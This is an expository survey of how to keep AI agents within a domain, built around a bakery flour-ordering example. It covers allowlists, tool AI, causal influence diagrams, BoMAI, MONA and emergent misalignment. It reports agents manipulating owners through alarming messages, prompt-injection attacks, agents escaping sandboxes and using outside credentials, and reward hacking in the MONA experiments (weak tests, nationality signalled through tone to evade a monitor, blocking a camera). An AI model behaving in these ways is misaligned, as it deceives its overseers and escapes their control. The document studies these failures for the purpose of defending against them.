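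Combinations of different tools are harder to foresee. In Baheri and Wei's test environment, one kind of harm occurs when the agent deletes a file and then sends a message. In another, the agent changes permissions too early, which does damage only when it later writes or deletes something. AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for AI agents, has 74 tools, which makes 5,402 ordered pairs and almost 389,000 ordered triples of different tools, too many to review by hand.

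*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) offers a language for writing rules about the order of actions, such as "authenticate before accessing data". Its system reached 100% compliance with the rules it had, but that figure doesn't cover rules that were missing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a permission system on 609 pairings of a task with an attack, and 18 attacks got through. In four of those cases, the policy didn't list the harmful combination of calls.

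Baheri and Wei suggest a partial check. If the facts in the model fully describe the situation, the agent's earlier history shouldn't help predict what happens next. When they deliberately left out whether a person had confirmed the task, their test found a problem in 4 of the 7 cases with enough data. They stress that the test can show a description to be inadequate but can't prove one adequate. The bakery would also learn little from it about the 80 orders if the mill handles the eightieth exactly like the first.

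### Acting through people

Even if flour orders are removed from the allowlist altogether, the agent can still get someone else to carry out plan B, like the confined agent that could only print advice. Using only an action on its allowlist, it writes to the owner that two distant mills have flour to spare, and she orders it.

The safe-state algorithm handles this badly. $\mathrm{Next}(s,\text{message})$ contains every state the owner might bring about after reading the message, and there is no obvious limit to what she might do. If the designer includes all of these states, the shield has to block every message. If the designer assumes that the owner will do nothing, the agent can write freely, but the guarantee depends on a false assumption.

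Permission systems mostly don't control what an agent writes. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) presents a system that strictly controls who receives a message but not its text. Progent doesn't cover attacks that only change what an agent writes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent has permission to send email, a hidden instruction can make it leak sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. Anand and colleagues say their shield can't be applied where an agent has to deal with people.

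An owner who orders flour after an honest warning is doing her job, and the bakery is better off for it. The trouble starts when the agent chooses its words for their effect on her. Let $q$ be the probability that she books the distant flour after reading the message. Using the earlier figures for plans A and B, the agent's chance of success is

$$P(U \geq 500) = 0.90 + 0.08\,q$$

An accurate message ("we have enough unless the usual delivery is late") might give $q = 0.3$ and a score of 0.924, while an alarming one might give $q = 0.95$ and a score of 0.976. An agent that ranks messages by this score would send the alarming one.

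A designer can replace the agent's free text with a fixed menu of messages. If the menu has eight messages, each one carries at most 3 bits of information, far too little to name a mill or argue for a plan. The agent can still send "flour low" when there is plenty of flour, but the owner can check the storeroom.

### Tool AI

In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed that AI systems could be limited to giving advice. *Tools versus agents* quotes definitions in which a "tool AI" calculates which action would maximise some quantity, then explains the result to the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. An "agent AI" makes the same calculation and carries out the action. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces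 his example of a tool, Google Maps, which he considered far better than himself at planning routes.

*Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would show both to its users, who would presumably choose the second.

Critics worry that a system can act through its advice. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that a system's answers might manipulate its users, for example into asking easier questions. Karnofsky's account contains a reply. He distinguished a tool from an AI that has its own goals and is locked in a box, and argued that Google Maps isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to word its directions in a way that makes drivers follow them. This is a good reply for a program that calculates a route and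 prints it, but a weaker one for a system that was rewarded in training when users took its advice, because such training favours persuasive wording even if nobody intended it.

People may also be unable to judge the plan. Karnofsky's tool has to describe the likely intermediate outcomes, which helps, and the owner can ask for more detail. But an accurate summary of plan B could still leave out the bakeries that will find no flour on Wednesday, unless she thinks to ask about them.

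There is also pressure to remove the person who reads the system's advice. A trading program or an autopilot can't wait for someone to read it. A bakery owner has time to read it but may stop doing so. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* mentions one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But if the owner approves everything without reading it, the tool is effectively an agent that acts after a short delay.

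### What the limits cost and how well they hold

It is easy to make a system perfectly safe if it doesn't have to be useful. Baheri and Wei note that a shield that permits only stopping always meets its safety target, and they call it "safe and useless". *MetaPermit* (2026) points out that a system can block an attack and still leave the user's task unfinished, so a low rate of successful attacks in tests isn't enough to show that the system works well.

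In small, well-described settings, restricting an agent's actions can involve almost no loss of usefulness. Baheri and Wei tested their shield on a simulated file system with a handful of tools, using a scripted agent and six versions of small language-model agents. Some runs included a hidden instruction to delete records and email them out. The most dangerous agent caused harm in 84.7% of its runs without the shield, while no agent caused harm in 1,050 runs with it. The largest language model completed 55.3% of its tasks both with and without the shield. A mid-sized model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because a blocked call made it go back and get the confirmation it had skipped.

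Anand and colleagues also found improvements with a shield that blocks a call if it would leave no compliant way to finish the task, and that suggests a next step. On a set of banking tasks, the share that Qwen3 completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 37% to 80%. For Qwen3.6, a stronger model, the share rose from 82% to 90%. Without suggestions, agents often repeated the same blocked call.

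Results are much more mixed when the agent can send email, make payments and read the web. The best-known strict design is CaMeL. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan, while another reads outside material but can't use tools. A program tracks the source of each piece of data and checks it before every tool call. An email can then supply a date for the calendar but can't add a step to the plan.

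Xu and colleagues compared these systems on AgentDojo, using 15 freely available models, most of them small. The usage figures are in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
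| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL and CapLite stop nearly every attack, but they also prevent agents from completing more than half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. CaMeL requires the model to write its plan as a computer program, and a common cause of failure is that the program doesn't run. CapLite permits a payment only if the user's request states the amount and the recipient. If the owner says "pay the mill's invoice", the amount appears only in the invoice, so the system has to ask her. The test counted every such question as a failure, so CapLite would do somewhat better with an owner available to answer, but these questions explain only 8–12% of its failures.

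Progent's own evaluation is more favourable. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the share of tasks completed. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and all of those were approved automatically in the test. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, since a language model writes Progent's rules in both studies. Xu and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them small, and the rules these models wrote blocked many legitimate calls and still let through 676 attacks in total. However, using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem, because within two model families the larger models let more attacks through under Progent.

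In other tests, agents also completed more tasks with Progent than with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that they completed 60.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with Progent and 29.9% with CaMeL. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) reports completion rates of 6% with Progent and 0% with CaMeL. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness a structural limitation of allowlists. That seems right for open-ended work, where nobody can predict which actions a task will need. The bakery agent's job is much more predictable, so an allowlist should make it lose less of its usefulness.

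All these attacks come from outsiders who plant instructions, while plan B comes from the agent itself. An allowlist blocks the same calls in both cases. But an attacker usually wants one particular thing, such as a payment to a particular account, whereas the bakery agent can use any permitted route that gets it more flour. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that an allowlist would stop plan B.

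An allowlist also works only if the agent can't get around the code that enforces it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a test environment Anthropic had deliberately weakened, its model Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Similarly, a bakery agent with no permission to order flour might find the owner's password for the mill's website saved on the same computer and use it to place an order.

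## Limits on what the objective counts

A designer can also change the bakery agent's objective so that plan B no longer scores higher than plan A, while leaving the agent free to book distant flour. The agent's goal already concerns only the domain and plan B still scores higher, so restricting the goal to the domain is not enough.

### Indifference to whatever lies outside

A purely local goal also gives the agent no reason to protect anything beyond the boundary. Suppose mice get into the bakery's flour. The agent can buy traps or a device that drives the mice through the wall into the café next door. If the device is slightly more reliable, the agent buys it, because the café doesn't count toward its score.

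A participant in an online discussion of Stuart Armstrong's work on reduced impact gave a more drastic example, in which an AI builds self-copying machines with a safeguard that stops them from multiplying inside its own region. The AI has no reason to restrict them elsewhere, so they overrun the rest of the world. Another participant had suggested making the AI distrust any computation that runs outside its region, so that it wouldn't turn the rest of the universe into computers. The AI would then have one less reason to use the rest of the universe, but it still wouldn't care what happened there.

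Adding the outside world to the score creates the opposite problem. An agent that earns points when other bakeries have enough flour has a reason to manage the whole flour market. The designer wants an objective that gives the agent nothing to gain from changing the outside world, along with a separate safeguard against careless harm, such as a penalty on impact or a short list of permitted actions.

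### Tracing the paths to the score

Whether changing the mills could bring a gain depends on what affects what, and a designer can draw that. A causal influence diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for its score and one for each other variable that matters. An arrow runs from each node to whatever it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. With $D$ for the choice of plan, the bakery's diagram is

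$$D \rightarrow W \rightarrow S \rightarrow U, \qquad D \rightarrow S$$

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define a control incentive exactly. Let $\pi^*$ be a best plan, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the score if the variable $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while everything else went ahead as under $\pi^*$. The agent has a control incentive on $X$ if, for every best plan,

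$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U]$$

This is essentially the earlier test for whether something is a means. Plan B scores lower if the mills stay as they would have been without the plan, so the agent has a control incentive on $W$.

Everitt and colleagues then prove that a designer can often rule out such an incentive without knowing any numbers. In a diagram with a single decision, a control incentive on $X$ is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the score. An agent that makes many decisions fits this format if the diagram treats its whole policy as one choice. If there is such a path, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the real numbers may not, for instance if the mills never have any flour to spare.

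The weather passes the test because no arrow leads to it from the agent's decision. The agent therefore has no control incentive over the weather, even though a wet summer spoils wheat and the agent would do better if it could choose the weather.

Now suppose that flour ordered today can't arrive before Saturday. The mills still affect Saturday's stock, but no path leads from them to Friday's loaves, so plan B scores 0.90, the same as plan A. Because the plans tie, the agent might still pick B. A tiny penalty for each order would break the tie. If the objective also counts the following Friday's loaves, the mills can again affect what it counts.

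Designers can also cut a path by changing what the system is rewarded for, instead of relying on timing. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts also change the user's opinions, and a more emotional user may click more predictably, so a path runs from the posts through the opinions to the reward. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions.

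The bakery's owner could do something similar by scoring each plan on the number of loaves a forecast predicts under ordinary deliveries. But the forecast has to leave out the effects of the agent's own flour bookings. If she updates it every month with real output from weeks when the agent had reserved distant flour, the score will again include the benefit of reserving it.

The diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and they don't handle causal relationships well when those change over time. They also don't cover side effects. In the bakery's diagram, an arrow would run from the decision to the café's mice but none would lead on from the mice, so the agent has no incentive to control them but may still send them next door. Most importantly, whoever draws the diagram has to know which arrows belong in it. An owner may believe that no flour can arrive before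 Saturday only because they haven't heard of a mill that makes same-day deliveries.

### An agent in a sealed room

The Saturday delivery suggests a general strategy of fixing the agent's reward before its actions can affect anything outside. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent built on this idea, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), which works in episodes.

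1. The agent's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1.
2. An episode lasts for at most $m$ such exchanges. The agent chooses its actions for the reward it expects within the current episode, and rewards in later episodes count for nothing.
3. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves. The agent gets zero reward for every exchange that remains.
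4. Only then can the operator walk out and do something that the agent's words have influenced. By that time, the rewards for the episode are fixed.

In symbols, the agent in episode $i$ maximises

$$V = E\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{i,j}\right]$$

and no path runs from its actions through the outside world to any $r_{i,j}$ in that sum. Its actions can affect rewards in later episodes, since the operator comes back, but those rewards aren't in the sum. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious and present it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

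The agent may know that there is a world beyond the door. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer this without ever observing it. An earlier version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), argues that even an omniscient agent would carry on with its task, although it would know exactly how to seize control of its reward. BoMAI could therefore know everything about mills and freight, and booking flour would still earn it no reward before the door opens.

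To learn, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over an episode falls towards zero and that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

### Why the agent needs a preference for small models

The argument above describes how the room really works, but the agent acts on what it believes, and it has to learn what determines its reward. It could believe that its reward is the number the operator enters or the number in a certain memory cell of the computer, and both beliefs would fit all its experience equally well. An agent with the second belief might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changes the memory cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved diagram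 of the setup doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well.

Their solution is to make the harmful belief less probable from the start. BoMAI's candidate world models are computer programs that have limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A program that tracks the outside world while the door is shut must spend some of the limited memory on it. A program can avoid this by treating the outside as frozen during the episode and catching up afterwards. Leaving aside a factor for the number of internal states in the program, the starting probability of a model $\nu$ is proportional to

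$$\beta^{\,\mathrm{Space}(\nu)}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

where $\mathrm{Space}(\nu)$ is the memory it uses during an episode. Suppose the memory-cell model needs 20 more bits than the operator model. With $\beta = 0.5$, it starts out about a million times less probable. As long as both models predict the same observations, no evidence changes that ratio, and the agent always plans with its most probable model.

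The resulting theorem concerns what Cohen and colleagues call benign models. In a benign model, the rewards of an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have changed. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles on benign models for good approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, every model used is benign}) = 1$$

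The proof assumes that the agent's candidate models include the true description of the world, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every model that is accurate but not benign uses more memory than the true one. The last assumption is plausible, because tracking a room and a city should take more memory than tracking a room. Cohen and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks, comparing the number of variables in each task with the size of the smallest neural network that scored above the median. The networks were 8 units wide for a pendulum with 3 variables and 1,600 wide for a walking robot with 24. But another walking task with 24 variables needed only 400 units, so network size reflects the difficulty of a task as well as its number of variables.

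The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. That seems likely, but their argument is informal. No one can run BoMAI either, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

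### Leaks, persuasive answers and longer jobs

The argument fails if any effect of the agent's actions can leave the room and change its reward before the episode ends. If the computer's wiring gave off a radio signal that somebody outside could pick up, the agent might recruit that person to break in and enter a reward of 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose putting the operator in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, a second concrete box, and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. They say a nation or a large company could afford to build this. An ordinary bakery agent has no such isolation, since every email it sends affects the outside world.

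The operator is also in the room, and the agent can try to influence him. It could threaten to cause damage outside unless he gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can affect the outside only through him, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. They treat deception more as a practical nuisance. BoMAI earns its reward for a convincing answer, which may be wrong. They suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the answer, and repeating this until the operators are good judges of the subject.

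That reply doesn't ensure that plans stay inside a domain. If the bakery's owner sits in the room and rewards whichever plan looks most reliable, BoMAI will print plan B, just as the confined agent could. Its reward doesn't depend on whether she follows the advice. The design removes the agent's incentive to seek power outside the room, but the effects of its advice still depend on the operator's judgement.

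Useful work often takes longer than an episode can last. If the episode ends on Tuesday but the loaves can't be counted until Friday, the owner has to reward a plan for how good it looks on Tuesday. To reward the actual result, she would have to keep the room sealed until Friday, build it around the ovens and do without deliveries. The problem is worse for scientific research. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that success in new science depends on outcomes and on overcoming varied obstacles the system hasn't met before.

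Experiments can partly show how much performance is lost by keeping episodes short. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents try to speed up the software that runs AI systems, compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs with the same total computing time. The long run won 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. But the result varied by model. OpenAI's Astra did better with long runs on all six tasks, while Anthropic's Claude did better with short runs on three of them. The short runs were also independent attempts. An operator could instead carry each episode's result into the next, so a chain of short episodes might lose less performance.

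### MONA

A less extreme approach is to leave the agent connected to the world but limit how far ahead its training rewards reach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. In the multi-step kind, it takes several steps to do so, and no single step would be enough.

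Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action $a$ at step $i$ that maximises the reward for that step plus all the rewards it expects later:

$$r(s_i,a) + E\left[\sum_{j>i} r_j\right]$$

MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate before seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues draw the causal influence diagram and prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive only on the current state, reward and approval. An ordinary agent also has a control incentive on every later state and reward.

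In the bakery example, an email reserving distant flour brings the agent no immediate reward, but ordinary training would still reinforce it because it makes Friday's loaves more likely to be ready. Under MONA, the reward for the email depends only on what the owner thinks of it at the time. If she dislikes tying up other people's flour, the agent learns not to send it, even though it works. MONA therefore keeps training from rewarding plans the overseer wouldn't have endorsed. It restricts the agent to a domain only if the overseer disapproves of steps outside that domain.

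Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings and gave the ordinary and the MONA agents the same rewards at each step. Two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code would pass. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

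The other job was to review loan applications without regard to nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor hardly ever caught it. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

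The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 5 moves, the agent earns 0.95, while a 20-move route that blocks the camera earns 1.80. Unlike the MONA agent, an agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera.

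The overseer's approval has to be independent of how the agent's actions turn out. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the outcome as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. So the bakery owner shouldn't wait until Friday and then approve whichever emails turned out to help.

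MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that looks up the expected answers. Likewise, if the owner approves of an email that books six mills, all of plan B fits into one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps smaller than the smallest one that could do unacceptable harm, and they acknowledge that this may severely limit a very capable system. MONA also reduces performance. They doubt that it could have produced move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a move that human experts at first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think monitoring is the better thing to try first.

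In earlier Camera Dropbox experiments, approval came from a perfect judge or a noisy version of one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the judge with simple classifiers trained on examples to tell honest play from hacking. The first two rows below come from data that the original researchers released.

| Training | Hacked the camera | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
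|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. Training was several hundred times shorter than in the original, and most results came from a single run, so it's unclear whether longer training would bring back the useful behaviour, the hacking or both. A real overseer will also be imperfect, so this is the most important open question about the method.

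### The objective a system actually learns

By definition, BoMAI's algorithm computes the plan that maximises its episode's reward. A neural network trained on that reward is not guaranteed to maximise it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour.

If a designer trains the bakery agent in a simulated shop with nothing outside it, the agent might learn to care about Friday's loaves, or it might equally learn to keep the flour shelves full, since full shelves always went with good results in the simulator. Nobody could tell these two goals apart during training. Once the agent has an email account, however, an agent that wants full shelves has a use for every mill it can reach, and a Friday deadline will not remove its reason to involve them.

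Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap in MONA. It removes training's incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model may still pursue them for other reasons, for instance because its developers have given it a character that favours such hacks. Barnett and Gillen are more pessimistic. They expect systems that can automate large scientific projects to develop unintended and catastrophic goals if they are built with current methods.

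The best evidence that narrow training can have broad effects is emergent misalignment. When researchers train a language model further on a narrow, flawed task, such as writing insecure code, some models then behave badly on questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping training earlier prevented it and kept 93% of the task performance on average.

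That makes the problem look avoidable with a small loss of performance on the task, but the loss may be hard to escape. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules on one narrow task. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The two results are consistent if the bad behaviour comes with the last few points of task performance.

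Skill may also affect how far bad behaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned bad answers in one of five invented domains. The bad behaviour spread furthest to the other domains from tasks the model had already mastered, though the comparison rests on only six data points. If the pattern holds, a highly skilled specialist would be the hardest system to keep narrow.

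Other researchers doubt how solid the phenomenon is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the correction turned out to depend on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch the models between misbehaving and behaving well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores can shift a lot when a different judge rates the same answers, and that nobody has settled why narrow training spreads so widely. These experiments also measure behaviour only in answers to questions, which doesn't show that a model has acquired a goal. They do show that a designer can't assume the effects of training will be narrow because the last round of training was.

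A system that has never seen anything but its domain may be different. In the comments on Barnett and Gillen's *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, readers argued over whether a chess program could ever form goals about the real world. One view was that chess programs lack such goals only because they aren't clever enough, and that people who discovered they lived in a simulation might well want to stop its operators from switching it off. The reply was that training on chess alone selects against any thought about the outside world, however large the program, because such thoughts use up resources that could go into better chess.

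The reply is convincing for a program that is trained from scratch and receives only chess positions as input, but it doesn't apply to a bakery agent built on a language model, because the model's earlier training covered far more than baking.

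## Limits on the model used for planning

The bakery agent can keep all its knowledge of mills and still find no advantage in plan B if it plans with a model in which the mills carry on as usual, whatever the agent does. It is hard to define "as usual" and to handle cases where the agent's actions change the mills anyway.

### Replacing the rest of the world with a forecast

The basic technique comes from research on faster planning rather than safety. A planner that tracks every mill, lorry and rival bakery has far too much to compute. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, showed how a planner can keep a small set of local variables, including all those that directly affect its observations and rewards, and replace everything else with a forecast. They call this influence-based abstraction. One of their examples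 is a waiter, who may need to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it.

The local model makes its predictions with the formula

$$P(x' \mid x, a, h) = \sum_{w} P(x' \mid x, a, w)\, I(w \mid h)$$

For the bakery, the symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the state of the shop now, and $x'$ is its state at the next step.
- $a$ is the agent's action.
- $w$ is the part of the outside world that touches the shop directly, here whether the mill delivers or not.
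- $h$ is the local history that helps to predict $w$, meaning things the agent has seen and done in the shop.
- $I(w \mid h)$ is the forecast, the probability of each outside state given that history.

The formula combines the results in the shop for each possible outside state, weighted by the forecast. Suppose the loaves are ready with probability 0.98 if the mill delivers and are never ready if it doesn't. If deliveries fail in 8 weeks out of 100, plan A scores $0.92 \times 0.98 + 0.08 \times 0 \approx 0.90$. The model only has to include the probability of delivery, which sums up how lorries, harvests and other customers affect the shop.

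Sometimes an agent needs to remember very little history. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a Mars rover that can navigate better when a satellite sends it a route. The satellite has to manage its battery and may have other rovers to help, but the rover can predict the satellite's behaviour by remembering only whether and when a route arrived. In another example, two robots search a house for a lost object, and each has to remember where it has been. If neither has found the object yet, that is a clue to where the other robot is, but a robot can interpret the clue only if it knows which rooms it has searched itself.

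### Why an exact forecast brings plan B back

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that with an exact forecast, the best plan in the small model is as good as the best plan in the full model. This is ideal for saving computing time, but it is a problem for a designer who wants to keep plans inside the shop, because the best plan in the full model is plan B.

Plan B can regain its high score because $h$ can include the agent's own past actions. If the agent reserved distant flour on Monday, an exact forecast lowers the chance of a failed delivery from 0.08 to 0, and plan B's score returns to 0.98. The forecast still includes the benefit of changing the mills, even though the model no longer contains them.

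Deleting the agent's bookings from $h$ doesn't solve this. A confirmation email from the mill is an observation, so it stays in $h$, and it predicts a delivery just as well as the booking does. An agent that plans several steps ahead would then send the booking to receive the confirmation. The forecast must not depend on anything the agent's plan could bring about, but it must still use news the agent had no part in, such as a report of a strike.

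The simplest solution is a frozen forecast $I_0(w)$, which stays at some default whatever the agent does:

$$P_0(x' \mid x, a) = \sum_{w} P(x' \mid x, a, w)\, I_0(w)$$

With the default set at 8 failed deliveries in 100 weeks, both plans score 0.90, and a tiny penalty for each order makes the agent choose plan A.

Freezing the model can make its predictions less accurate. Suppose the failure rate of 8 in 100 dates from before the bakery became one of the mill's biggest customers. The bakery's ordinary orders now strain the mill, and deliveries fail in 12 weeks out of 100. Plan A now succeeds with probability $0.88 \times 0.98 \approx 0.86$, but the frozen model still predicts 0.90.

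| Forecast | Predicted score of plan A | Predicted score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.86 | 0.98 | B |
| Frozen at the old figure | 0.90 | 0.90 | A |

The frozen forecast is wrong about both plans. The restriction is meant to produce the error about plan B, but the error about plan A is a defect that can lead to poor decisions inside the shop. Suppose the agent could keep an extra week's flour in the storeroom, which would raise the chance of success to 0.98 but whose expense would lower the score by 0.10. The frozen model predicts a gain of 0.08 before that deduction, so the agent rejects the idea. The true gain is 0.12, so the extra flour would have raised the score by 0.02 overall.

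### How much a wrong forecast can cost

Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, proved a limit on such losses. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best plan under the exact forecast $I$, and let $\hat V$ be the value the agent really achieves when it plans with an approximate forecast $\hat I$. Then

$$V^* - \hat V \;\leq\; 2\,T^2 R_{\max}\, \max_{t,h} \lVert I^t(\cdot \mid h) - \hat I^t(\cdot \mid h) \rVert_1$$

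where $T$ is the number of steps and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, positive or negative, at a single step. The last term adds up the errors in the forecast probabilities, at whichever step and history the forecast is worst.

The bound is very loose for the bakery. If the forecast's largest error is to put the probability of a failed delivery at 0.08 when it is really 0.12, the forecast is off by 0.04 for a failed delivery and by 0.04 for a successful one, a total of 0.08. With five daily steps and a reward of 1 on Friday, the bound on the loss is $2 \times 25 \times 1 \times 0.08 = 4$, although the agent can't lose more than 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.04, every forecast of a failed delivery would have to be within 0.04 percentage points of the true probability.

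Congeduti and colleagues say the bound may be too cautious because it assumes the worst error at every step. It is also impractical to compute for large problems, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with time. They derive a version that uses measured errors, but it requires a large enough sample for every possible history. But in their experiments on three simulated tasks, involving a rover, traffic lights and firefighters, the agent did better as the average error of its learned forecast fell.

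The traffic task also shows how easily a learned forecast can let outside influence back in. The agent controls the lights at one of four junctions and sees only the area around it. Cars that leave this area may re-enter the network elsewhere and return later, so the agent's light settings affect its future traffic. A forecast trained on the full local history can learn this effect. That is useful to a city that wants shorter queues, but it is the same problem as the mill's confirmation email if the designer wants the agent's plans to stay within its own junction.

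The bound also treats losing plan B like any other loss. After a booking, the true chance of a failed delivery is 0, so a forecast frozen at 0.08 is off by 0.16 in total. A designer who minimises the error over all histories will therefore train the restriction away. The error needs to be small for histories in which the agent stays within its domain and large for those in which it has reserved distant flour.

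### A learning world and a planning world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes a design that keeps the accurate model separate from the altered one. He describes two "worlds", which the agent uses in a cycle.

1. In the learning world, which represents the real environment, the agent acts and records what happens. From these records it learns to predict the results of actions as accurately as it can.
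2. The agent then builds a planning world from these predictions and its current situation. The designer has specified changes that make the planning world differ from the real one.
3. The agent works out the best policy for the planning world.
4. It performs that policy's next action in the real world and starts again.

Holtman's main example is a stop button that stops the agent in the real world. In the planning world, pressing the button has no effect on what the agent can do next, so the agent gains nothing directly by guarding it. The agent may still know that the button works, since the learning world can include that fact, but it doesn't use the fact to rank plans.

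For the bakery, the designer would cut the arrow from the agent's decision $D$ to the mills $W$. With the same symbols as before, the two diagrams are

$$\text{learning world:}\quad D \rightarrow W \rightarrow S \rightarrow U, \qquad D \rightarrow S$$

$$\text{planning world:}\quad W_0 \rightarrow S \rightarrow U, \qquad D \rightarrow S$$

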